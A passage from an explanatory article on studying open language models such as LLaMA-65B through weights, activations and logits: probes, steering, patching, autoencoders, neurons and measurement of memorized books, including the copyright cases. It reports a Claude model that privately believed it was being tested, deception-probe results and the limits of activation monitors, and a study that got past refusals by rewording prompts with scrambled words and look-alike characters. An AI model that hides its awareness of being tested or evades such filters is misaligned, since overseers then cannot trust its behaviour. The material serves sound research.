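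In another test, the 27B model received a copy of itself with eight rows of one down-projection overwritten by noise. The copy solved none of the text problems before the repair and 33% after it. On six sets of image questions the model had not seen during the repair, the copy regained 83% of the original's accuracy. The noise was 200 times the matrix's normal spread, so a simple scan for unusually large rows would have found the damage. Natural faults, like super weights, may be much harder to spot. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests on networks of up to 7 billion weights, warns that an edit can improve the intended behaviour and harm unrelated abilities.

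### Why inspection needs a running model

LLaMA-65B has almost four million times as many weights as the game network. In the most compact text format Kundu found, which uses about 2.6 tokens per weight, printing them all would take roughly 170 billion tokens, an eighth of the text LLaMA-65B trained on. No model can take in that much at once, so an AI reader would have to sample the weights or summarise them with code, and would face the same problems as a human doing so. The structure also gives the reader less help. In the game network, 93% of the weights touch a labelled input, while in LLaMA-65B less than 1% are in the two tables that connect the model to its vocabulary. The rest link activations that nobody has labelled.

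A weight affects the output only by multiplying an activation, so even a large weight does nothing if its input is always zero. To predict from the files alone whether a model will flatter a user or get stuck in a loop, a researcher would have to work out which activations the relevant texts produce, which amounts to running the model by hand. Kundu's result on flattery is the best evidence that this limit isn't absolute. Claude picked the flattering version of Gemma in all six attempts when it had only the weights and the vocabulary, including the vocabulary's table of weights. But it was choosing between two versions of a 270-million-parameter model, and it knew which trait to look for. No one has published a reading of weights that revealed an unsuspected trait in a model anywhere near the size of LLaMA-65B.

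Even finding super weights, the individual weights a model can't do without, takes more than reading the files. Anyone with the files can list LLaMA-65B's largest weights in an afternoon, but the list wouldn't show which of them, if any, the model can't do without. Researchers could find out with a single prompt using Yu and colleagues' method, but they would need the hardware to run the model and would have to record its activations.

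## Watching and altering the model's internal activity

A company that offers a model through an API normally discards the activations once it has returned the text. Customers can't reconstruct them from the text, because many different internal states lead to the same next word. Outsiders who want to record or change activations therefore need the weights and the hardware to run them, or a host that lets them do so.

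Recording the model's internal activity is easy for someone who can run it. The hidden states from all of LLaMA-65B's layers take about 1.3 megabytes per token at two bytes a number. Recording is harder for hosts, because they process many customers' requests together and the usual research tools do not run inside their software. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that runs inside this software and matches each activation to its request. A host can use it to observe activations in the background or to stop a request before the next token appears.

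### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether a text has some property, such as being false. To build one, a researcher runs the model on labelled texts and saves the activations x from one layer, often at the last token. The researcher then fits a list w of the same length and a single number b, so that

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

comes out near 1 for texts with the property and near 0 for the others. The product w · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A probe on LLaMA-65B's hidden list would have 8,193 weights of its own, and the model's weights would stay as they are.

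A long answer gives one list of activations per token, so the probe also needs a rule for combining them. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares several rules on Llama-3.3-70B, including one that takes the highest rolling average. The probes add very little computation because the model already produces these activations while it answers.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) rebuilt a deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on Llama 3.3 70B, and got matching results. A randomly chosen deceptive answer scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one 96.3% of the time. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary answers, the probe caught 86.7% of the deceptive ones. At that threshold, a service that gives a million honest answers a day would get 10,000 false alarms a day. The test used role-playing,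 so the figures may not hold when a model deceives without being asked to.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, but the model may not use that information. The probe may also have learned to recognise something that merely accompanies the property, such as a style of wording. To test these possibilities, a researcher has to change the activations and see how the model's output is affected.

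### Steering and Inference-Time Intervention

Steering adds a fixed direction to the activations while the model writes. A steering step replaces the activations x with

x + α v,

where v is a list of the same length and α sets the strength.

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of altering a model's internal activity, using LLaMA-7B as well as Alpaca and Vicuna, which other groups had fine-tuned from it. They wanted to reduce false answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on subjects about which people often hold mistaken beliefs. The test's true and false answers gave them 5,918 labelled question-answer pairs.

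LLaMA-7B has 1,024 attention heads. For each head, Li and colleagues trained a probe to classify answers as true or false from the head's 128 activations at the last token. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best classified 83.3% of held-out question-answer pairs correctly. Calling every answer false would score about 56%, because most of the answers are false. They selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For each of these heads, they computed the direction v from its average activations on false answers to its average on true ones, and the standard deviation σ of its activations along v. At every token they added ασv to each selected head's output, with α set to 15 in the main LLaMA-7B test.

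| Model | True and informative answers | With steering | Perplexity on web text | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% | 43.5% | 8.7 | 11.9 |
| Alpaca | 32.5% | 65.1% | 12.9 | 18.5 |
| Vicuna | 51.5% | 74.0% | 13.9 | 28.8 |

The LLaMA-7B result used 5% of the questions to find the directions, and the Alpaca and Vicuna results used half. The score also counts informativeness, so a model cannot do well by always replying "I have no comment". Steering doubled Alpaca's score, but it made all three models worse at predicting ordinary text. Vicuna's perplexity, converted here from the reported loss, more than doubled. Raising α made LLaMA-7B more truthful but also more likely to decline to comment.

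As a control, Li and colleagues tried random directions, which raised LLaMA-7B's score only from 30.5% to 31.2%. The chosen directions raised it to 42.3% in the same comparison, so the gain depends on the direction. The probe's own direction, w, raised it only to 34.8%, although w was fitted to separate true answers from false ones. The best direction for detecting a property may therefore be a poor one for changing the model's behaviour.

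The model scored 49.5% with worked examples in the prompt, more than with steering alone, and 51.4% with both. Steering barely changed LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA, but it raised accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test not used to find the directions, from 35.7% to 40.2%.

Li and colleagues found that probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than LLaMA-7B's own answers, and suggested that the model often "knows" the truth without stating it. The comparison is uneven because the probes were trained on labelled examples and only had to judge an answer, while the model had to write one.

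Because the added numbers are the same at every token, anyone with the weights can also store them in the model's files. Li and colleagues published a copy of Llama 2 7B edited this way.

### Patching

Patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. If the answer changes as the copied activations predict, they had a causal role in producing it. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used patching to study how a model keeps track of which facts belong to whom. One of their texts puts Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asks which city Bob lives in. Their main results are on Meta's 33-billion-parameter model, which they call LLaMA-30B. The procedure has four steps:

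1. Run the model on the original text and save its activations.
2. Run it on a second text with other people and countries, and save those activations too.
3. Replace the activations at "France" with those at the matching country in the second text, and hold all the others fixed.
4. Ask where each person lives.

After the swap, the model named the new country's capital as Alice's city and still named Bangkok as Bob's. Changing the positions of the activations had little effect, so the model was not simply matching the first person to the first country. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model adds the same abstract tag to a person and that person's country.

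To test this, they estimated the difference between the first pair's tag and the second's by averaging over many texts, then used it to swap the tags on the two countries. Accuracy on the two questions fell from 99% and 100% to 0% and 3%, as expected if the model now confused Alice's city with Bob's. When they swapped the people's tags as well, accuracy returned to 97% and 99%. When they used random vectors in place of the tags, accuracy stayed at 97% or more.

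This is much stronger evidence than a probe could give, because the researchers predicted both the failure and the recovery. Feng and Steinhardt report the mechanism in every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model, but they also found a question-answering task that the model solves in another way. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), a later patching study that includes a small Gemma model, criticises some earlier work on binding for testing its explanation only in narrow settings. Because the researchers held the other activations fixed, the result shows where the model stores the pairing when someone asks a question, but not how the model built it.

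### Work on LLaMA-65B itself

Few researchers have published work on LLaMA-65B's own activations. The clearest example is *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which tests a method on all four LLaMA models. The method reads activations from the middle of the model but changes only the final token scores.

Every layer's list has the same length as the last one, so a researcher can multiply it by the output table and see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. Chuang and colleagues did this with LLaMA-7B. For easy words such as "was", the prediction settled by the middle layers, but for names and dates it kept changing until the last few. They inferred that the later layers add factual knowledge, and designed DoLa to amplify it. At each token, the program finds the early layer M whose prediction differs most from that of the final layer N. It then scores each candidate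 token by

log q_N − log q_M,

where q_N and q_M are the probabilities the two layers give it. Only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability are eligible, since otherwise an absurd token could win on a tiny difference.

On LLaMA-65B, DoLa raised the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative from 34.8% to 49.2%. Most of this gain came from the model declining to answer less often, 4.8% of the time instead of 19.1%. The share of true answers rose only from 50.2% to 54.3%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 51.2% to 54.0%. DoLa seems to help LLaMA-65B, but these results are weak evidence that the model's late layers hold the facts, because the layer-by-layer analysis was on LLaMA-7B. The comparison with Li and colleagues' steering also covers only LLaMA-7B, where steering scored 43.5% and DoLa 40.8%.

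### A forbidden word in Llama 2

LLaMA-65B is a base model with no trained refusals, so researchers interested in refusal studied later chat models. Even a simple case of a model holding back an answer proved very hard to explain.

Researchers told Llama 2 chat models to answer truthfully in one word but never to say "California", and then asked which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in. Forbidding the correct answer cut the models' odds of giving it by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, compared with forbidding a wrong one. The researchers then patched the 7B model's 1,057 parts one at a time to find which ones suppressed the word. They found that 35 parts accounted for the effect: 28 attention heads and seven feed-forward layers.

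The researchers could not turn this list into an explanation. Some of the strongest heads suppressed whatever word they attended to, whether or not it was forbidden. The researchers exploited this by forbidding "floor" and calling the model "an obedient assistant from California", and the 7B model then answered "Bay". The researchers concluded that they had mostly failed, and suggested that some behaviour may have no explanation simpler than the full computation.

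They did not prove this, and their own results give some reason to doubt it. They found no such trick for the 70B model, though they did not look hard, so a larger model may suppress words more cleanly. But the 70B model had 34 suppressing parts, about as many as the 7B. A reader also objected that banning a correct one-word answer is an odd request, and that the model probably learned these mechanisms for more complicated uses. The group replied that many ordinary uses of language models are just as far from their training data.

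### Sparse autoencoders and the random-network test

Probes need labelled examples of a property chosen in advance. To discover what the activations contain without choosing a property first, researchers need to divide them into meaningful pieces. The obvious piece is the neuron, which in LLaMA-65B is one of the 22,016 entries in the expanded list inside a feed-forward layer. The model has about 1.76 million neurons. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are the wrong unit because many respond to unrelated things. In one image model, a single neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept across several neurons, which is called superposition.

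A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to separate the concepts again. It turns a list of activations x into a much longer list f made up almost entirely of zeros, and then rebuilds x from f:

f = TopK(A x + a), x̂ = B f + b.

In this common version, TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices A and B and the lists a and b to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Since only a few entries can be active at once, researchers hope each will represent one concept, which they call a feature. They then use a language model to generate a proposed label for each feature from the texts that activate it. Researchers can also use each column of B as a direction for steering.

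Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes an autoencoder for Llama-3-8B whose features were labeled automatically and could be adjusted by the company to change the model's output. Doing the same for LLaMA-65B would take a lot of computing power. With 64 features for each entry in the model's 8,192-entry activation vector, a ratio used in published tests, the autoencoder for one layer would need 524,288 features and about 8.6 billion weights, more than ten times as many weights as the layer itself has.

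Autoencoders also lose information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing a single layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions usually makes a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that it is hard to make this conversion to compute reliably, and guessed that autoencoders could still be useful.

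The features may not even reflect anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights were replaced with random numbers. A language model labelled the features, then used each label to judge which highlighted words in a text had activated the feature. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the labels worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. As a control, they gave the trained model random numbers in place of its input tokens, and the scores fell close to chance.

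A random network can score well because it still passes on patterns in the text. If a word always enters as the same list of numbers, a feature can detect that word without any learned computation. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Earlier researchers had found clear differences between trained and random networks in one-layer language models and models of chess. The random-network test is therefore a good reason to distrust high average scores, but it doesn't show that every feature is an artefact.

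### The return to individual neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. They used neurons for circuit tracing, which identifies the parts of a model that cause a particular output and how they affect one another. Using neurons avoids both the need to train an autoencoder and the errors it introduces.

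In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative sides of its activation. From preliminary audits of the open-weight Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

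Part of the disagreement is about what counts as one function. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself". Because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", someone who sees only the finished neuron may think its functions are unrelated. Cammarata says the percentages depend on such judgements and on the weakest activation that counts, and should serve only as a rough guide.

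Tigges, Kowal and other colleagues of Cammarata's at Goodfire tested the claim in more detail in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its feed-forward parts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they tested to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, since even a vague description such as "sports" would rule out most random text. More convincingly, they used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

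inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At the largest Gemma's share, LLaMA-65B would need roughly 380,000 neurons per token. Even if each had a clear label, nobody could read an explanation that long, so clean neurons would not by themselves make a large model understandable.

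*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. When a neuron is active, the down-projection adds that neuron's column to the hidden list, much like a small steering step that the model learned by itself. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it does the same job for both by adding "John".

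*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers use several tests of whether a unit has a single meaning, and that a unit can pass one and fail another. Cammarata's 90% and Shone and Dunlap's 1% therefore measure different things, although both make neurons look more useful than they did in 2023.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons in open-weight models by what activates them and what they add. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to steer the models worked about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models.

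### From full explanation to monitoring

While the work on neurons revived hopes of explaining whole networks, two of the largest interpretability teams were turning to narrower goals. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on AI safety. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team now favoured work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

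A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but Lindsey also gives two other reasons for studying internal activity. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the output miss more. Claude models had also taken part in security incidents, and investigators wanted to know what was happening inside the models during those incidents.

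*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into sentences. One copy of a model learns to describe a list of activations in words, and another learns to rebuild the list from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not check whether a description is true, so the researchers confirmed their main cases by other methods. Lindsey says Anthropic now bases monitors on tools that turn activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

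Outsiders can't run these tools on Claude, because its activations stay with Anthropic and its hosts, but they can test the methods on open models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and finished versions of their tool for popular open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, released another tool, with a public demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B. Like the early predictions in DoLa, it shows which words the middle layers represent, but it first estimates how changes at those layers affect the output. Nobody outside the companies knows how well findings from open models apply to closed ones. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises this doubt about the neuron results, because the leading companies don't publish their models' designs. The author still expects at least some of the work to transfer.

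## Measuring what the model memorized

A model sometimes stores specific passages of its training text in its weights, which is called memorization. A researcher who can run the model can find such passages using only its logits and a copy of the text, without interpreting weights or activations.

### The probability of a passage

One way to test whether LLaMA-65B has memorized a paragraph of a novel is to prompt it with the first half and see if it writes the second half. Getting a memorized passage out of a model this way is called extraction. Measuring the probability of the true continuation is more informative, because sampling is random and the same prompt may produce that continuation once and something else the next time.

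With the weights, a researcher can calculate this without generating any text. The model can give logits at every position in its input, not only the last. The researcher runs the whole passage through the model once, true continuation included, and looks up the probability of each token that actually comes next. Because attention uses only the current and earlier positions, these are the probabilities the model would have given while writing the passage. For a prompt of a tokens and a continuation of j tokens, the probability of the exact continuation is

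p_z = Π P(z_t | z_1, …, z_{t−1}), with t running from a + 1 to a + j.

A continuation's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. If the model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, the whole continuation has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For 100 tokens at 90%, the probability is less than 0.003%. At 50% per token, which is still a confident prediction for ordinary prose, the probability of a 50-token continuation is about one in a quadrillion.

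With open weights, a researcher can compute the probability of a given continuation in one pass. A customer of a service that returns only sampled text would have to estimate it by counting how often the continuation appears. A continuation with a probability of 0.1% appears once in 1,000 tries on average, and estimating that probability to within about 10% would take around 100,000 tries.

### Two hundred books, ten characters at a time

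Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used this calculation on 200 books and 14 open-weight models. They gave each model 50 tokens of a book and computed the probability that it would produce the book's next 50. They counted the continuation as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. The calculation assumed a temperature of 1 and sampling from only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so a continuation has zero probability if any of its tokens falls outside those 40.

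The researchers started at the beginning of each book and moved a 100-token window forward ten characters at a time. A window usually covers 300 to 400 characters, so neighbouring windows overlap almost entirely, and a memorized passage is unlikely to be missed because of where a window starts. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, which gives about 27,000 windows. Someone who could only sample text from the model would need about 27 million prompts to try each window a thousand times.

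Cooper and colleagues summarize each book by its coverage, the share of its characters that fall within at least one extracted continuation. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. The researchers drew half of their sample at random and chose the other half themselves, including bestsellers, some obscure academic titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. Well-known books are therefore overrepresented, and the sample is too small to estimate how much of Books3 as a whole any model memorized.

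### Ruling out lucky guesses

A good model also predicts text it has never seen, so a high probability might reflect skill rather than memory. To check, Cooper and colleagues ran the procedure on Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose developers say they did not train it on whole copyrighted books. In Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, the procedure found only widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. They also tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training data cutoff. In one of these, a novel with about 62,000 windows, only the copyright notice passed the threshold. The most probable other continuation had a chance of about one in ten quadrillion, 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold.

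These checks make false alarms unlikely, but the method misses a lot of memorized text. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The coverage figures are therefore lower bounds on how much a model has memorized.

### What the LLaMA models stored

For most of the books, most of the models produced little beyond the copyright page. The exceptions are large:

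| Book | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-65B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 14.3% | 73.6% | 71.8% | 88.8% |
| *On Liberty* | 11.1% | 73.1% | 49.7% | 90.8% |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 11.4% | 72.6% | 74.0% | 84.2% |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | 16.8% | 67.3% | 71.2% | 81.2% |
| First *Harry Potter* book | 2.0% | 34.8% | 36.4% | 96.3% |
| *The Hobbit* | 2.4% | 19.8% | 15.0% | 68.7% |
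| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 1.6% | 8.4% | 7.9% | 14.3% |
| *Ulysses* | 0.3% | 1.6% | 10.1% | 76.1% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

A test on 200 books provides some of the best evidence available on LLaMA-65B itself. Coverage was below 2% for most of the books but above 65% for several classics. On random passages from Books3, even Llama 3.1 70B reproduced only about 0.6%. Developers can fairly cite an average like that to say that memorization is rare, but it doesn't reveal the few books that a model has stored almost whole.

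LLaMA-65B memorized far more than LLaMA-13B, though size may not be the only reason. Meta trained the 13B model on only 1 trillion tokens with the same mix of sources, so its training covered each book about 1.6 times on average, compared with 2.23 times for the 65B model.

The comparison between LLaMA-65B and the 33-billion-parameter model, which Cooper and colleagues call LLaMA 1 30B, is cleaner because both trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For the famous lines from *The Great Gatsby* that call Tom and Daisy "careless people", the smaller model had the higher probability of producing the exact text, 35.2%, so someone prompting it would need fewer than three tries on average. This example used a 25-token prompt and a 32-token continuation, a shorter split than in the main tests, so its probability is not comparable with theirs. Larger models memorize more on average, but a smaller model can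 memorize a particular passage better. The lines also appear on many web pages, so the result is weak evidence of the effect of training on the book.

Coverage also depends on how many attempts one allows. For the first *Harry Potter* book, LLaMA-65B's coverage falls from 34.8% at the standard threshold to 25.5% if the probability must be at least 1%, 15.0% at 10% and 4.4% at 50%. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage is still 43.3% at the 50% threshold. LLaMA-65B has stored a good deal of the book, but much of it is hard to extract by ordinary sampling.

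High coverage also doesn't mean that the model would write the book from beginning to end. Each 50-token continuation follows a prompt taken from the book, so anyone extracting text this way would already need at least half of it. Cooper and colleagues tried a more demanding test with Llama 3.1 70B. They gave it only "Mr. and Mrs. D" from the first line of *Harry Potter* and used beam search, a method that follows several candidate continuations at once and keeps the most probable. The program fed the model's own output back to it, 50 tokens at a time, and inserted the next chapter heading when the output stopped at the end of a chapter. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. LLaMA-65B would probably diverge from the text much sooner, since it has gaps over about two thirds of the book.

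### Why the data recipe mattered

A test of memorization is easiest to interpret when the tester knows that the text was in the training data. Touvron and colleagues named their two book collections, Books3 and Project Gutenberg, which distributes public-domain books. Anyone with a copy of Books3 could therefore look up which books LLaMA-65B had trained on. The team also removed books that overlapped with another by more than 90%, so repeated editions should not explain much of what the model memorized.

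Developers disclosed less about the training data of later models. Meta's use of Books3 to train Llama 2 became public only when authors sued the company and obtained internal documents. For Llama 3, Cooper and colleagues rely on Meta's statements that it kept the same data practices, and on their own extraction results. They don't know whether DeepSeek, Alibaba or Google used Books3 for the other models in the study. For those models, they claim only that the training data included particular passages, not that it included whole books.

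Even with the recipe, the cause of a high figure is often unclear. *The Great Gatsby*, *On Liberty* and *Pride and Prejudice* are all in the public domain, so LLaMA-65B's training data may include copies from Project Gutenberg and the web as well as from Books3. *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is still in copyright in the United States, but it is also widely quoted and copied. The figure for *Ulysses* rose from 1.6% in LLaMA-65B to 76.1% in Llama 3.1 70B. The two models are close in size, so the increase must have something to do with how Meta trained the later one. According to Cooper and colleagues, Llama 3 also trained on books from LibGen, a pirate library, which may explain part of the difference. Outsiders can't test this without the data and training code.

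### What the results mean for copyright suits

Courts hearing American copyright suits over language models have to decide whether training on a protected book is fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission. They may also have to decide whether the model itself is a copy of the books it memorized, and whether its output infringes. Cooper and colleagues leave the training question aside because measuring the finished weights has little bearing on it.

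The results from Cooper and colleagues help authors argue that a model is a copy of their books. A model that can reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter* contains the book in some form, and the researchers argue that the law might treat it as a derivative work. American courts have so far not been receptive to this argument. If a court accepted it, the consequences would be worst for open-weight models, because whoever distributes the weights also distributes the stored books. Cooper and colleagues assume a million downloads of Llama 3.1 70B and point out that each could count as a distribution of *Harry Potter*. Statutory damages can reach $150,000 per work, and a court could order copies of the model destroyed. The researchers see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly than closed ones, which may have memorized just as much.

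The results also help the companies. Many of the suits are class actions on behalf of all authors whose books a company used, and the members of a class must have suffered similar injuries. Memorization varies too much to meet that requirement, even between books by one author. LLaMA-65B has a coverage of 8.4% on Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* and zero on his memoir *The Beautiful Struggle*. The first is largely a collection of essays from *The Atlantic*, so copies on the web may account for the difference. One of the legal argument's main authors, Lemley, has represented AI companies in copyright cases.

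The case most closely tied to LLaMA is Kadrey v. Meta, which Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and other authors brought in 2023. In November of that year, Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed every claim except the one for copying their books to train LLaMA, according to *Kadrey v. Meta, 2023* (2026), an entry in PayAuthors' record of AI copyright cases. In June 2025, he ruled that the training was fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). He found it highly transformative, meaning that Meta had used the books for a very different purpose, and saw no evidence that it had harmed the market for the 13 plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs have asked for permission to appeal, arguing that other rulings on the question already differ, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

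Extraction might not have changed the outcome for Kadrey. His novel *Sandman Slim* was in LLaMA's training data, but none of the models in the table reproduces more than about 0.4% of it. A German court has taken a different view of memorization, holding in a case brought by the music rights society GEMA against OpenAI that both the output and the memorized text inside the model can be infringing copies. The case was under appeal in January 2026.

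The claims still pending in Kadrey v. Meta concern how Meta got the books. In January 2025, Chhabria let the authors add claims about Meta's alleged use of torrents to download LibGen (PayAuthors, *Judge lets authors amend their complaint against Meta to add claims*, 2026). People who download a torrent normally upload parts of it to others at the same time, so the authors accuse Meta of distributing their books as well as copying them. Meta replies that uploading is inherent to torrenting and is therefore part of its fair use. Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* that a Meta engineer wrote a script to prevent seeding, which is uploading after a download has finished, but it apparently did not stop uploads during the download. On 11 September 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Meta to hand over the command histories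 of every server it had used for torrents.

On 19 October, Hixson went further in an order that covers Kadrey's case and four related suits. Meta must name everyone who took part in deciding to download the pirate libraries LibGen and Anna's Archive, or to use torrents to do so, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026). It must also explain how it acquired nine terabytes of pirated books that it later deleted. Measuring the weights can't settle these claims, since Meta could have shared a book by torrent even if its models memorized none of it.

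### Extraction without the weights

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues looked for memorized text without starting from a particular book. They gave models, including LLaMA-65B, short snippets as prompts, generated a great deal of text and searched a large collection of web pages for matches of at least 50 tokens. Less than 1% of LLaMA-65B's output matched, though this was a higher share than for LLaMA-7B. People can also extract memorized text from models they can't download. Nasr and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it start producing passages from its training data.

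Nasr and colleagues estimated how much memorized text a model produces when nobody is looking for a specific passage, while Cooper and colleagues measured how strongly a model has stored a passage they already had. Nasr and colleagues had no access to the training data of LLaMA or ChatGPT, so they could recognise a memorized passage only if it appeared in their own collection of text, and they counted anything else as new. Their method works on a closed model because it needs only output, but it can't show that a given book is absent from the model.

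Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract specific books from four commercial models of 2025. They sent each model the opening of a book and an instruction to continue the text exactly as in the original. If the reply matched at least 60% of the next short stretch, they kept asking for more until the model refused, the model reached an ending or their budget ran out. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 followed the instruction as first sent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not at first, so the researchers sent many versions of it with scrambled words, odd capitals and look-alike characters until one worked.

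For the first *Harry Potter* book, they got these shares of the text in long, nearly exact stretches:

| Model | Altered instructions tried | Share of the book extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost all of four books, two of them in copyright. Most experiments on other books recovered 10% or less. Ahmed and colleagues notified the companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The procedure still worked on some systems at the end of that period.

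These results show that closed models can store whole books and that filters and refusals don't reliably stop the models from reproducing them. They also answer an objection to the work on open models, that companies with commercial products might have prevented this kind of memorization. Researchers didn't need access to the weights to prove that a model had memorized a book.

Ahmed and colleagues could not measure how much the models had memorized, because the services returned no logits or token probabilities. Without these, they could not calculate how likely a passage was or run a window across a whole book. GPT-4.1's 4.0% is the clearest example. The model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, and its weights may hold the rest of the book or very little of it. The settings also differed from model to model, and the researchers warn against reading the figures as a ranking.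 With Llama 3.1 70B, a low figure for a book can't result from a refusal or a filter, because researchers read the logits directly.

### Testing whether a text was in the training data

An author may only want to know whether a company trained on a book at all. Extracting a passage shows that the model trained on that passage, though possibly from a source other than the book. A failed extraction is inconclusive. LLaMA-65B trained on *The Beautiful Struggle* about twice, because the book is in Books3, but its coverage is zero.

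Researchers have therefore looked for weaker traces, a task known as membership inference. Shi and colleagues proposed one of the best-known methods, Min-K% Prob, in 2023. They reasoned that an unfamiliar text usually has a few words that a model finds very surprising, and that a text from the training data should have fewer of them. The method takes the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, calls this set E and averages their logarithms:

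score = (1 / |E|) Σ log P(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}), for the tokens i in E.

With k at 20, the score of a 100-token passage depends on its 20 least likely tokens. A higher score suggests that the passage was in the training data. Like the extraction measure, the score takes one pass through an open model to compute. It can also be computed for a closed model if the service returns token probabilities, as OpenAI's once did for GPT-3. Shi and colleagues used the score to argue that a GPT-3 model had trained on books from Books3.

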